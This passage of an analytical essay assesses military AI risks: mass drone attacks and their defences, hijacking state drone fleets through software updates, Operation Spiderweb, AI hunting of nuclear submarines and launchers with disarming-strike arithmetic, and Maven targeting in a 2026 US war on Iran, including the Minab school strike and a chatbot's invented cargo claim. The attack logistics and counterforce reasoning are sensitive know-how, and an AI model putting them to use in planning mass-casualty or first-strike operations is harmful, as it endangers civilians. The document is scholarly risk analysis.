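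Founders Pledge's *What happens when war gets automated?* revisited Aguirre's estimate in 2026 and judged that Ukraine's drones had almost reached it, at around $1,000 for each Russian soldier killed. If each drone cost $500, this would mean one death for every two drones. That rate is hard to reconcile with the Russian numbers, unless Ukrainian pilots are several times more effective. Most of these drones also had a skilled pilot, whose training and wages the $1,000 figure probably leaves out.

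The debate over cost per death may be misplaced, because almost any state with an army can afford half a billion dollars, or even five times that. So if no government has bought such a force, it is for some reason other than price.

### Would the defences hold?

In *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), Paul Scharre, who led the working group behind the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, called the film good propaganda and a poor argument. He accepted that the technology existed but objected to four of the film's assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) reprints: that governments will mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence works against them, that governments can't keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists can coordinate very large attacks. He was scathing about the second. He wrote that the United States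 was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and catch small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

In *Why You Should Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, Russell, Aguirre, Conn and Tegmark (2018) doubted that anyone could quickly develop cheap defences for whole cities. They pointed to the Blitz, the German bombing of British cities in 1940 and 1941. Britain had every reason to stop the bombers, yet after nine months and 40,000 sorties its countermeasures were at most 1.5 per cent effective.

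Events have gone against both sides of the argument. Russell told Crowder that he knew of no effective countermeasures, but according to Choussat, 75 per cent of some types of drone now never reach their targets. That is better for the defender than the 0.3 in the example. Nets that serve the same purpose as Scharre's chicken wire now cover miles of Ukrainian road.

These successes may not carry over to self-guided drones, because jamming, the most important defence in Ukraine, doesn't stop them. Shooting down a small drone can cost more than the drone itself. Nets protect a road, but drones can get round or through them, and nobody can cover a whole city with nets. Axios' *Pentagon stares down "drone swarm" threat* (2024) reported that General Erik Kurilla, then the commander of American forces in the Middle East, urged Congress that year to invest in high-powered microwave weapons against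 mass drone attacks. These weapons burn out electronics and can disable many drones at once. Choussat objects that walls block the pulse, so the defender has to fire before the drones spread out among the buildings.

The formula doesn't show that a drone's chance of arriving rises with the size of the attack wherever defenders have to shoot drones down one by one. If a city's interceptors can destroy 20,000 drones before they run out, they can stop all of an attack by 10,000 but only 2 per cent of an attack by a million. Most cities, unlike Kharkiv, have hardly any interceptors. For a surprise attack on an unprepared city, the row with nine drones in ten arriving is more realistic than the original example.

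The Blitz is a less straightforward precedent than Russell and colleagues suggested. The bombers got through almost every time, and each carried far more explosive than any small drone, yet they killed about 43,000 civilians, or roughly one per sortie. Guns stopped few of the bombers, but sirens, shelters and evacuation protected civilians by lowering the chance of finding a person in the formula. Locked doors and closed windows would also lower that chance somewhat for drones, and people would learn this within the first hour of an attack.

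Choussat expects most of the deaths to come after the initial attack, because drones that had not found a target would remain ready to strike and keep out food and ambulances. If he is right, the formula underestimates the deaths. But thousands of $500 drones would have to keep working outdoors for weeks while soldiers cleared them, which seems doubtful.

### Factories, transport and motive

Maas and colleagues thought production would constrain drones. They cited a 2019 forecast that the world's armed forces would buy about 2,000 attack drones over the following decade, and noted that consumers bought around five million drones in 2020. Their caution was reasonable then, but the forecast now looks much too low. If Putin's number is even roughly right, one country now makes a million drones in about eight months. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, expects the production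 of cheap, precise weapons to accelerate. Production capacity no longer rules out the example, although a country at war would have to divert those drones from its front line.

Transport is the stronger objection. Turchin noted that small drones could fly for only about ten minutes, which limited them to one or two kilometres, and that the vehicles to carry them closer would cost more than the drones. Bigger drones fly further but cost more and are easier to spot. Launching would also be slow. A hundred sites that each sent up one drone every ten seconds would need about 28 hours to launch a million. By then, everyone who could take shelter would have done so, and the attacker would have lost the surprise that made it plausible for each drone to have a high chance of reaching its target.

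It is also unclear what purpose such an attack would serve. Scharre doubted that governments would build small drones to massacre civilians, and so far he seems to be right. Russia and the United States want large numbers of drones, but mainly to kill soldiers and destroy vehicles and ships. They can already threaten cities with nuclear weapons.

Choussat thinks weaker states might see it differently. A government without nuclear weapons could use the threat of a drone massacre as a deterrent, since drones would endanger a larger area than poison gas and, unlike a disease, would stay where they were sent. The technical demands are also lower than on a battlefield, because an attacker who wants to kill everyone doesn't need drones that can tell enemies from friends and civilians, which is the difficult part. The drones that proposed attacks on white pickups in the Pentagon's trial would have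 been good enough. The drones also wouldn't have to coordinate, so the small swarms in the Western tests don't show that such an attack is far off.

A deterrent has to reach the enemy, though. A weak state that wanted to threaten a distant superpower would need missiles, ships or agents to carry its drones, and if it has plenty of missiles it can threaten cities without drones. Turchin also worries about unattributed attacks and attacks staged to incriminate somebody else. Either seems possible with a few dozen drones, but an attacker that sent a million could not expect to stay anonymous or escape retaliation, because very few governments could send that many and investigators would have hundreds of thousands of wrecks to examine.

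These obstacles mostly disappear when a government attacks people on territory it already controls. It can launch drones from nearby, faces no air defence and can continue for months. Maas and colleagues mention mass repression and genocide as exceptions to their generally sceptical view, and Aguirre warns that software could choose victims by ethnic group or clothing. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the genocide needed many thousands of willing participants to kill at least half a million people in about a hundred days, mostly with machetes and small arms. Drones would remove that need, and with it the chance that some participants refuse. The claim about operators is strongest in this situation, which gets much less attention than an attack on a foreign city.

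Maas and colleagues accepted that autonomous weapons could cause mass casualties in a city but doubted that they could kill a million people. That doubt still looks right, although one of their reasons for it has weakened. Zachary Kallenborn, writing for the Modern War Institute, wants to classify armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction because they can exceed any casualty threshold. A large enough swarm could do so in principle, but so could enough artillery fire. The practical question is whether anyone could bring enough drones within range of enough people.

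### Small groups

The threat of retaliation may not restrain terrorists. Russell and colleagues argued that autonomy would shift power towards them, because a group without an army can attack on the scale of a state only if its weapons need no soldiers. Islamic State had an estimated budget of $2 billion in 2015, which Russell and colleagues thought would probably buy millions of small autonomous weapons if a black market existed.

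At $500 each it would buy four million. But Islamic State then governed several cities and taxed their inhabitants, and few groups have had that kind of income. A group without territory also has nowhere to test, store and prepare huge numbers of drones, and Maas and colleagues doubt that it could do so undetected. In the Crowder interview, Russell suggested that drone makers could check who is placing large orders, as companies must for certain chemicals under the treaty that bans chemical weapons. He conceded that small quantities would get through.

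Groups have so far used small numbers of drones. *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (Scharre, 2018) describes an attack on a Russian air base in Syria with 13 homemade drones (Turchin gives 31). It predicts larger attacks with more autonomy, but not on a scale that would justify the term "weapons of mass destruction". With the chances in the example, a thousand drones would kill 75 people. If nine in ten arrived, they would kill 225, about a fortieth of ten thousand.

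A group that wants to kill at random already has simpler means than drones. A reader commenting on *Drone WMDs don't need any new technology* made this objection and saw assassination as the real use for drones. That use seems plausible, since a drone can get past bodyguards while its owner is elsewhere. Forecasters on the website Metaculus expect killings at about this level, with a 75 per cent chance, according to Founders Pledge, that autonomous drones will kill more than 50 people outside a military conflict before 2035. Assassinating the wrong politician during a crisis could start a war that killed far more people, but the drones would not have killed them directly.

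### Taking over a state's drones

A group that can't build a large drone force might hijack a state's. Turchin and Maas et al. both raise this possibility, but only in general terms. Hijacking would bypass the obstacles that make large-scale terrorist use unlikely, because the state would already have paid for the drones, armed them and moved them into position.

There is a modest precedent for hijacking military drones. In 2011 Iran obtained an American surveillance drone and said its engineers had taken over the navigation, which American officials disputed. Even if Iran's account is true, it took over only one aircraft. To turn thousands of drones on civilians, hackers would need a flaw that all the drones shared and a way to reach them while they were ready to fly.

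Autonomy changes where that flaw would be. A drone without a radio link is hard to hijack in the air for the same reason it is hard to jam. Attackers would have to get in earlier, through a software update or the computers soldiers use to plan missions. From there they might alter the software on many drones at once, including the rules that set which area a drone stays in and when it switches itself off. General Marks's plan to standardise American units on one or two systems would let a single flaw affect more drones.

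Russell favoured built-in geographic limits and remote off switches, while admitting that people can defeat any computer security. Jammers can also block the radio signal that an off switch needs. It may be safer for a state to store most of its drones in warehouses with their batteries removed, because hackers could do little with those drones. The state would then need longer to use them in an emergency, and a government that expects a sudden attack may not accept the delay.

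## Threats to nuclear forces: Operation Spiderweb and the search for hidden launchers

Small drones can destroy weapons that a nuclear power relies on to deter attack. In Operation Spiderweb, on 1 June 2025, the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) used them to attack air bases deep inside Russia and wrecked about a dozen aircraft, most of them bombers that can carry nuclear missiles.

### How the drones reached the bombers

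The SBU, Ukraine's security service, began planning Operation Spiderweb in November 2023. Russian bombers were firing cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, and the SBU wanted to destroy the bombers on the ground. Its drones could fly little more than ten kilometres, and the Belaya air base in Siberia is over 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine, so the SBU had to transport the drones most of the way by road.

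SBU agents smuggled drones and explosives into Russia and packed them into wooden cabins with roofs that opened by remote control. In UNN's Ukrainian news report *Head of the SSU revealed some details of the "Spiderweb" special operation*, the SBU's head, Vasyl Maliuk, says the cabins had solar panels and batteries to keep the drones charged in case the attack took place in winter, and that the SBU had to bribe Russian customs officers to get this equipment into the country. Local lorry drivers, who did not know what they were carrying, then brought the cabins to within five to ten kilometres of the bases, according to NIDS, the research institute of Japan's defence ministry.

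The SBU used 117 drones, each with a 1.6-kilogram charge designed to burn through an aircraft's skin and explode inside. Each pilot had a specific aircraft to hit and a model of the terrain around it. CEPA, an American research institute, reported that the pilots controlled the drones from Ukraine through Russian mobile phone networks, which hid the control signals among ordinary data traffic.

Autonomy played a small part. The Security Service of Ukraine's *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’* says that some drones lost their signal and used AI to follow a preplanned route, and that the warhead detonated automatically on contact. Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis by a defence intelligence company, identified the control software in the footage as ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that can fly a drone between programmed points without recognising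 anything. CEPA thought that image recognition might have guided the final approach but had no direct evidence.

People chose every target in Operation Spiderweb beforehand, so the drones were not autonomous weapons. An attacker could repeat the operation today without AI. Better software would remove the need for a phone network and a pilot for each drone.

### Counting the wrecks

The SBU said it had hit 41 aircraft and destroyed most of them. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said half were beyond repair, according to Daily Sabah, a Turkish newspaper. But American officials estimated that up to 20 aircraft were hit and around ten destroyed, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025).

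Janes compared videos of the attack with satellite images from before and after, and counted 12 aircraft destroyed, two damaged and eight possibly damaged. The destroyed aircraft were seven Tu-95MS heavy bombers, four medium-range Tu-22M3 bombers and a transport plane. The SBU also claimed hits on the Tu-160, Russia's other heavy bomber, but *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* (Liang, 2025) found no sign in the imagery that any Tu-160s were destroyed. Part of the disagreement may come from holes too small for a satellite to see but still enough to ground a plane. The attack on the fifth base, Ukrainka, failed because the munitions exploded on the way there.

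Seven Tu-95s are roughly a tenth of Russia's heavy bombers. Russia no longer makes the Tu-95 and completes about one new heavy bomber a year. Starchak (2025) calculated in *Ukraine’s Drone Attack on Russia’s Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications* that replacing the seven would therefore take at least seven years.

### Why there was no nuclear response

The Tu-95 can carry cruise missiles with conventional or nuclear warheads. The Missile Matters newsletter article *Did Ukraine Undermine Russia's Strategic Deterrent?* points out that Russia has no separate nuclear and conventional bombers and trains the same crews for both kinds of mission. Ukraine therefore could not attack the planes that bombed its cities without also attacking part of Russia's nuclear force, and such an attack can start an inadvertent escalation.

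Russia had widened its published conditions for using nuclear weapons seven months earlier. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024) lists several that seem relevant. Russia may use nuclear weapons if an enemy disables infrastructure that its nuclear forces need to respond, or if a conventional attack critically threatens its sovereignty or territory. It may also use them if it has reliable data that aircraft, missiles or drones have been launched on a massive scale and have crossed its border.

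None of these conditions fits Spiderweb well. The drones had crossed the border in lorries and took off inside Russia, and the loss of 11 bombers did not stop Russia's nuclear forces from responding. Meeting a condition also only makes nuclear use possible, and the president decides. Another paragraph of the doctrine treats an attack by a non-nuclear state with a nuclear state's support as a joint attack, which may be why it mattered that the United States said Ukraine had not warned it. PISM's *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine*, a Polish analysis, had described the new text as mainly an attempt to intimidate NATO, not a sign that nuclear use in Ukraine had become more likely.

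The bombers were also the part of its nuclear force that Russia could most easily do without. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that Russia deploys 892 strategic warheads on land-based missiles, 704 on submarines and about 200 at bomber bases. If Ukraine had destroyed every bomber, the land-based and submarine warheads, about 89 per cent of the total, would have remained. Russia probably never expected its bombers to survive a nuclear war, according to Missile Matters, since they stand in the open at a few known airfields. Starchak adds that Russia had used them for years to fire conventional missiles, first in Syria and then in Ukraine, which made them ordinary military targets in practice.

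Ukraine's lack of nuclear weapons probably helped too. Ukraine could not follow the drones with a strike on Russia's missiles, so Moscow had little reason to fear that a worse attack was minutes away. If American drones burned the same bombers during a crisis, Russian leaders might think a disarming strike had begun. Missile Matters also warns that destroying a missile submarine in port would be far more serious. Arms Control Today's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) counts an Indian attack in Pakistan in 2025 as another strike on nuclear-related infrastructure. Neither attack led to nuclear use, but two cases are too few to show that such attacks are safe.

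StratNews Global reported that Vladimir Putin told President Trump Russia would have to respond. The response stayed conventional. Russia also moved its bombers. Kristensen and colleagues found most of the Tu-95s at Ukrainka, in Russia's far east, and the Tu-160s scattered among several bases. Few Russian airfields can take such large planes. Hangars might have stopped the drones, and Starchak notes that the New START arms treaty allowed hangars. But the generals wanted the bombers to be able to take off quickly, and they assumed that nobody would dare to attack nuclear bombers.

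### Looking for submarines

Ukraine knew where the bombers were parked. Submarines at sea and missile launchers on trucks are much harder to destroy because an attacker has to find them first.

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so navies mostly listen for submarines. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but currents and layers of different temperature bend it, and ships and waves add noise. Modern submarines are so quiet that two sometimes collide because neither has heard the other. Sam Winter-Levy, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, described these obstacles in a 2026 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation.

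AI could help find submarines by combining clues that are too weak to mean much alone. A submarine makes sound, its steel hull slightly distorts the earth's magnetic field, and its movement can leave a faint wake that satellite radar may detect on the surface. Suppose a given patch of ocean has about a one in ten thousand chance of holding a submarine, and an odd sound, an odd magnetic reading and an odd ripple are each 20 times as likely if one is there. If the three clues are independent, they multiply the odds by 20 × 20 × 20, or 8,000, which raises the chance to about 44 per cent. A ship or a drone could then go and look. But if a passing freighter caused both the sound and the ripple, they count as only one clue, and software that treats them as two could send the ship to the wrong place.

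Physics limits the signals available to combine. A submarine's magnetic signal falls with the cube of the distance, so a sensor twice as far away picks up an eighth as much. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, is more hopeful about satellites with lasers, which he thinks could find even motionless submarines down to 200 metres in clear weather. That would be hard, because if clear seawater halves the light every 20 metres, a pulse travelling 200 metres down and back is halved 20 times, leaving about a millionth of it.

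Pimpale accepts that satellites would detect submarines only occasionally, and that an attacker would need underwater drones to follow them. Most of these drones have little endurance and have difficulty communicating without being detected. Winter-Levy adds that a defender can play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers or jam the sensors. Russia and China can also keep their submarines close to home, where foreign drones and sensors are easier to remove.

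Concealment has failed before, though. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines. The submarines were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, to reach the open Atlantic, and the Soviet Union was slow to adapt.

### Looking for trucks

Russia and China both have mobile launchers, which are easier to detect than submarines. Crews hide them under nets and bridges or in tunnels and move them in short bursts, often at night or under cloud. Radar satellites can image the ground in darkness and through cloud. AI is well suited to searching these images because armies parade their launchers in public, which provides pictures for training. American agencies probably already collect more data than their analysts can review.

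A sighting goes out of date quickly. If a launcher drives at 60 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives half an hour after the last photograph, the launcher could be anywhere within 30 kilometres, an area of about 2,800 square kilometres. If one warhead destroys launchers within three kilometres, the attacker would need about 100 warheads to cover that area. If the missile arrives ten minutes after the photograph, the attacker would need about 11. The real numbers would be lower because trucks mostly keep to roads, but fresh images and fast missiles clearly help the attacker. The defender has a simple response, which is to drive faster, since doubling a launcher's speed quadruples the area it could be in.

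If an army has 100 launchers and 400 decoys that the software can't tell apart from them, the attacker has to hit five times as many targets. In a crisis, the defender could also shoot down some of the satellites used to find the launchers. FPRI's *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (2020) describes the missiles and the hunt for them as evolving together. Tests of AI against older camouflage therefore don't show how well it would find launchers in a war.

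### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker who wants to escape retaliation has to destroy every target at nearly the same moment. If the attacker has probability *p* of destroying each of *n* targets, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is *p* to the power *n*.

| Targets | Chance for each | Chance of destroying all | Average number left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 submarines | 0.90 | 66% | 0.4 |
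| 12 submarines | 0.90 | 28% | 1.2 |
| 20 launchers | 0.95 | 36% | 1 |
| 100 launchers | 0.95 | 0.6% | 5 |
| 100 launchers | 0.99 | 37% | 1 |
| 100 launchers | 0.999 | 90% | 0.1 |

If an attacker has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each submarine and a 95 per cent chance of destroying each launcher, its chance of destroying all of a country's four submarines and 100 launchers is about 0.4 per cent. On these numbers the country looks very safe, because a single survivor can do enormous damage. Russia has 12 missile submarines, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons*, with an average of nearly 60 deployed warheads for each.

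The weak point is the assumption that each launcher's survival is independent of the others'. That would be reasonable if launchers survived for unrelated reasons, such as a cloud over one and a flat tyre on the truck next to another. But one new tracking method could expose all of them together. Suppose the method has an even chance of working. If it works, the attacker destroys each launcher with probability 0.999, and if it doesn't, with probability 0.901. The average probability is still 0.95, but the chance of destroying all 100 rises from 0.6 per cent to about 45 per cent, because the attacker has about a 90 per cent chance of destroying them all if the method works.

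Pimpale expects the same network of radar satellites to find both submarines and launchers. If it can, a country can't rely on its submarines as a backup in case it loses its launchers.

This should worry the defender more than it encourages the attacker. In the other half of the cases about ten launchers survive, so an attacker who doesn't know whether the method works would be risking its cities at even odds. Winter-Levy stresses that nobody can rehearse a disarming strike, but a navy can rehearse part of one by comparing its software's predictions with the positions of submarines it is already tracking by other means. It could learn in peacetime whether the method works, and its rival might never find out.

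### What fear of a first strike can do

Rivals would see a new missile shield or a million sensors on the seabed and have time to react, but they would not see software that gets more out of existing satellite images. A government that can't tell how well its rival is tracking its missiles may assume the worst and change how it handles those missiles.

A government worried about its launchers might first send them out of their garrisons more often and make them drive faster, which leads to accidents. Its rival might mistake this for preparation for war. The government might also worry about its headquarters. Nautilus Institute's *NC3 and Crisis Instability* argues that precise weapons and better sensors have made nuclear command systems even more vulnerable than the missiles. One remedy is to let officers launch without orders if they lose contact with the capital. Britain already has a similar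 arrangement. Each of its missile submarines carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country.

Delegating launch authority protects against a decapitating attack but increases the number of people who can make a mistake. If 20 commanders can each launch alone, and each has a one in 10,000 chance of doing so wrongly in a given year, the chance that at least one of them does is about one in 500 per year.

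The government could instead plan to fire on warning, before the enemy's missiles land. Its missiles would then no longer have to survive an attack, but its leaders would have only minutes to decide, and an error in the warning system could start a war. Pimpale expects states to rely more on firing on warning if they believe that AI threatens their deterrent.

The argument is plausible, and Cold War governments took all of these steps in some form. There is less evidence that AI is causing governments to take them now. After Spiderweb, Russia spread out some of its bombers, but there is no public sign that it gave more people the power to launch. Kristensen and colleagues believe that an order from Putin still needs the signature of the defence minister or the chief of the general staff.

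### Will AI end the ability to strike back?

In *The New Era of Counterforce*, the American political scientists Lieber and Press make the best-known case that nuclear forces are becoming vulnerable. Counterforce means attacking an opponent's weapons rather than its cities. Lieber and Press argue that states have protected their weapons by hardening and hiding them, but that accurate missiles have made hardening less effective and better sensors have made hiding less effective.

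The effect of accuracy is easy to calculate. Let *r* be the distance within which an explosion destroys a silo, and *m* the distance from the target within which half of all warheads land. A common approximation is:

chance of destroying the silo = 1 − 0.5^((*r* ÷ *m*)²)

When *r* and *m* are equal, the chance is 50 per cent. Halving *m* raises it to 94 per cent. An attacker can also use the improvement to choose smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks that low-yield weapons could keep the deaths from a successful disarming strike in the tens of thousands, a toll that governments have accepted in ordinary wars. If the strike failed, millions of deaths would be far more likely. A president who believed the lower estimate might be more willing to take the risk.

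Critics have focused on hiding. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, objected that Lieber and Press had given no valid technical basis for including American submarines. A reviewer for ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, made a similar complaint. The past vulnerability of noisy Soviet submarines is weak evidence about the submarines at sea today.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani cites an argument by Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, that AI can also help the side that is hiding, by working out the best way to deceive an enemy's sensors. Winter-Levy adds that Geist thinks some of the search problems may be too hard to compute even for extremely advanced AI, though Winter-Levy is not sure he would go that far himself. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect second-strike capability to survive mainly because the defender's job is much easier.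 The attacker has to find every launcher, while the defender can use nets, dummies and faster trucks, which don't require the best AI.

Pimpale thinks a disarming strike has been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could cut the cost of developing and building military hardware to a tenth by the mid-2030s. In his example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, so a rival can add missiles for less than it costs to stop them. If AI cuts the cost of an interceptor to $100,000, the country with the missile shield gains the advantage, and the shield can stop the missiles that survive its first strike. This would take a large and lasting lead over rivals. Factories, test ranges and launch sites wouldn't become ten times faster just because engineers did, and a rival that saw thousands of interceptors going into orbit would have years to respond.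 Cheaper engineering also wouldn't make submarines easier to see through seawater, which absorbs light.

Lalwani and Winter-Levy concede that a very fast advance could leave a rival vulnerable until it adapted. They also describe a disagreement among nuclear strategists that better sensors won't resolve. Many academics think that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's weapons is pointless, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the United States. American policy has long favoured limiting the damage anyway, on the view that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. The academics' position implies that AI has to be nearly perfect before it matters, but if limiting damage is worthwhile, every improvement in tracking makes a first strike slightly more thinkable.

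The doubters seem to be right about Russia in the intermediate term, because it has hundreds of missiles and many submarines. Their case is less certain for countries with small arsenals. If each launcher again has a 0.95 chance of being lost, a force of 20 has a 36 per cent chance of losing all of them, about 60 times the figure for a force of 100. North Korea and Pakistan also have much less money than Russia for decoys, and no comparable missile submarines. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to have found every Chinese nuclear weapon. Most presidents would probably hesitate, but a small nuclear power has to plan for the possibility that one would act on such a claim.

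## AI targeting in the 2026 American operations against Iran

Software has already helped American commanders choose targets in a large air war. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, according to a White House count reported in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). They hit over 1,000 of these in the first 24 hours. CSIS estimated in *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* that this was ten times what they could have managed before Maven, the campaign's main targeting program.

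### What Maven does

Project Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to process drone video that nobody had time to watch. Google helped build it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The current Maven Smart System puts satellite and drone images, radar signals, intercepted communications and intelligence reports on a single map. In 2024, Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the Middle East, fed it data from 179 sources.

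In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, image recognition software draws a yellow box around a possible target. In the same program, the user selects it, compares nearby aircraft or other weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, orders the attack and watches the result. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said this used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections from one to the next by hand.

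The best public measure of the time saved comes from exercises in 2023 and 2024, when an American army corps's targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of a cell of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. During the Iran war, CENTCOM's commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that AI tools cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always decide what to shoot. DefenseScoop noted that he didn't name the tools.

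The role of language models is less clear. Palantir's software gives Maven's users access to Claude, a model made by Anthropic, which the Pentagon has since barred in a dispute over limits on military use. The Decoder, a technology news site, cited a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. But Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as an add-on that helps Maven's other parts work together, and reports that it does not itself recommend targets. Both accounts could be right, since the Post was describing the whole system. An anonymous official credited language models with making targeting five times faster, on top of the tenfold gain from image recognition, but no published test supports these numbers.

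The Pentagon does not seem to have disclosed how many of the 13,000 targets Maven first suggested, how long officers spent on each, or how many they rejected. An opinion article, *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), claimed that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 strikes. It links to a Reuters article from March, which can't support the claim because the total was not yet that high.

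### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives a death toll of 156, including 120 children. Egypt Independent reported that Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 adults dead.

The school's site had once been part of a base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces. By 2017 walls and separate entrances separated the school from the base, and a satellite image from 2018 shows a football pitch and playground markings. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. The old record still went into Maven with other candidates, and the site was listed in the output as a recommended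 target for the first day. These details come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg about an unreleased Pentagon review, and are summarised in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026).

In March, officials told the New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor made the same argument in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. By September, the officials who spoke to Bloomberg were listing overreliance on Maven among the causes. Some users had expected the program to flag outdated records, although it is unclear why. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

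These accounts conflict less than the headlines suggest. The mistake was already in the database, so the software didn't invent a target. But people relied on the software for a check it apparently wasn't built to do. According to EconoTimes, the retired general David Petraeus believes a human made the final decision, which is consistent with both accounts.

The Pentagon had still not published its findings in late November, so much of this account relies on anonymous officials. President Trump blamed Iran in March. A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack.

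Preventing the Minab strike would have required someone to compare an old label with newer pictures, so better image recognition alone would not have been enough. According to Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts, and less than 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Those figures date from 2024 or earlier, and Maven has probably improved since. Software can also compare labels with pictures. After the strike, Palantir added functions that check the intelligence behind a target for inconsistencies, and they have reportedly caught some.

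### How approval becomes a formality

Maven is officially a decision-support system because American policy requires a human to select every target. That person's approval can become a formality even if the policy doesn't change.

One reason is time, since a thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. Officers had longer than that for each target because many people work at once and planners had prepared some of the list years earlier. But hundreds of new locations were added to the lists of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, according to Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, which cites the Washington Post. Bloomberg's sources said the first day's pace left less time for extra confirmation.

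The best-known report of officers approving AI-selected targets within seconds comes from Gaza. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a program called Lavender had marked as a militant, mostly checking that the target was a man. The Israeli army said Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. Nobody has published a comparable figure for the American operations against Iran.

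More targets also mean more mistakes, even if the software's suggestions are no worse than a human's. Suppose 2 per cent of proposed targets are wrong and officers catch 80 per cent of these. If they review 100 targets a day, 0.4 mistakes get through on average. If they review 1,000 with the same care, four get through. If they rush and catch only 40 per cent, 12 get through, 30 times as many as with 100 targets. These numbers are invented, but they show why human approval of every strike is little assurance of safety unless we know what share of errors the officers catch.

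The software also narrows what officers consider. In the older process that Defense One describes, intelligence staff list possible targets and places not to strike, a specialist matches weapons to targets, a lawyer explains the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders. Any of these people might notice something odd. Maven speeds up at least some of these steps and presents a ranked list, and an officer can easily miss what isn't on it. Drew Cukor, who first ran Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time gathering data. Most of that time was surely wasted, but a person who has to check several sources on a building might find the one that lists it as a school. But a single system that included the 2019 note might have prevented the strike on Minab.

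The option of not attacking also tends to disappear. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military mainly uses these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems don't address whether hitting more targets leads to victory. In July Cooper reportedly told the White House that American forces had mostly exhausted the target list, but the war continued.

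The Pentagon had meanwhile cut the staff who might have objected. CENTCOM's team for preventing civilian harm shrank from ten people to one, and such teams across the department shrank to fewer than 20 people in total. None of them reviewed the Minab site before the attack. There is no sign that AI was the reason for the cuts, but they came as target lists were growing.

Automation bias worsens these risks, and experiments on it are also relevant to nuclear warning. An incident in the spring of 2026 shows how it can work with a language model. An American analyst asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship in the Middle East, and it wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN's report that American forces then made plans to intercept the ship. A newsletter's account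 of the CNN report, *“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), adds that the analyst used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, and that aircraft were already in the air when somebody caught the mistake. If that is right, the officers who received the report may not have known that a chatbot was behind it, in which case they would reasonably have treated it like any other report.

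This case is more worrying than Minab in terms of large-scale damage. The school strike there killed fewer than 200 people, far below the lowest tier's threshold of ten thousand. Boarding a Chinese ship because of an invented cargo would have been a confrontation between two nuclear powers.

Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS conclude that regulators are focusing on the wrong systems. The Pentagon's directive defines an autonomous weapon by what the munition does, but they argue that software that assigns targets across hundreds of weapons already selects and attacks those targets in practice, according to Small Wars Journal. This claim goes too far if officers do reject bad targets, but if they approve every target, it is hard to see how the software differs from an autonomous weapon.

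A military could test how carefully its officers check targets by slipping known false ones into its lists during exercises and recording how many the officers catch. Airport security does something similar when it projects images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to test whether screeners are paying attention. Militaries may avoid such a test because bad results would be embarrassing. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that it matters less who makes a decision than whether anybody checks the results afterwards.

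### The military case for speed and precision

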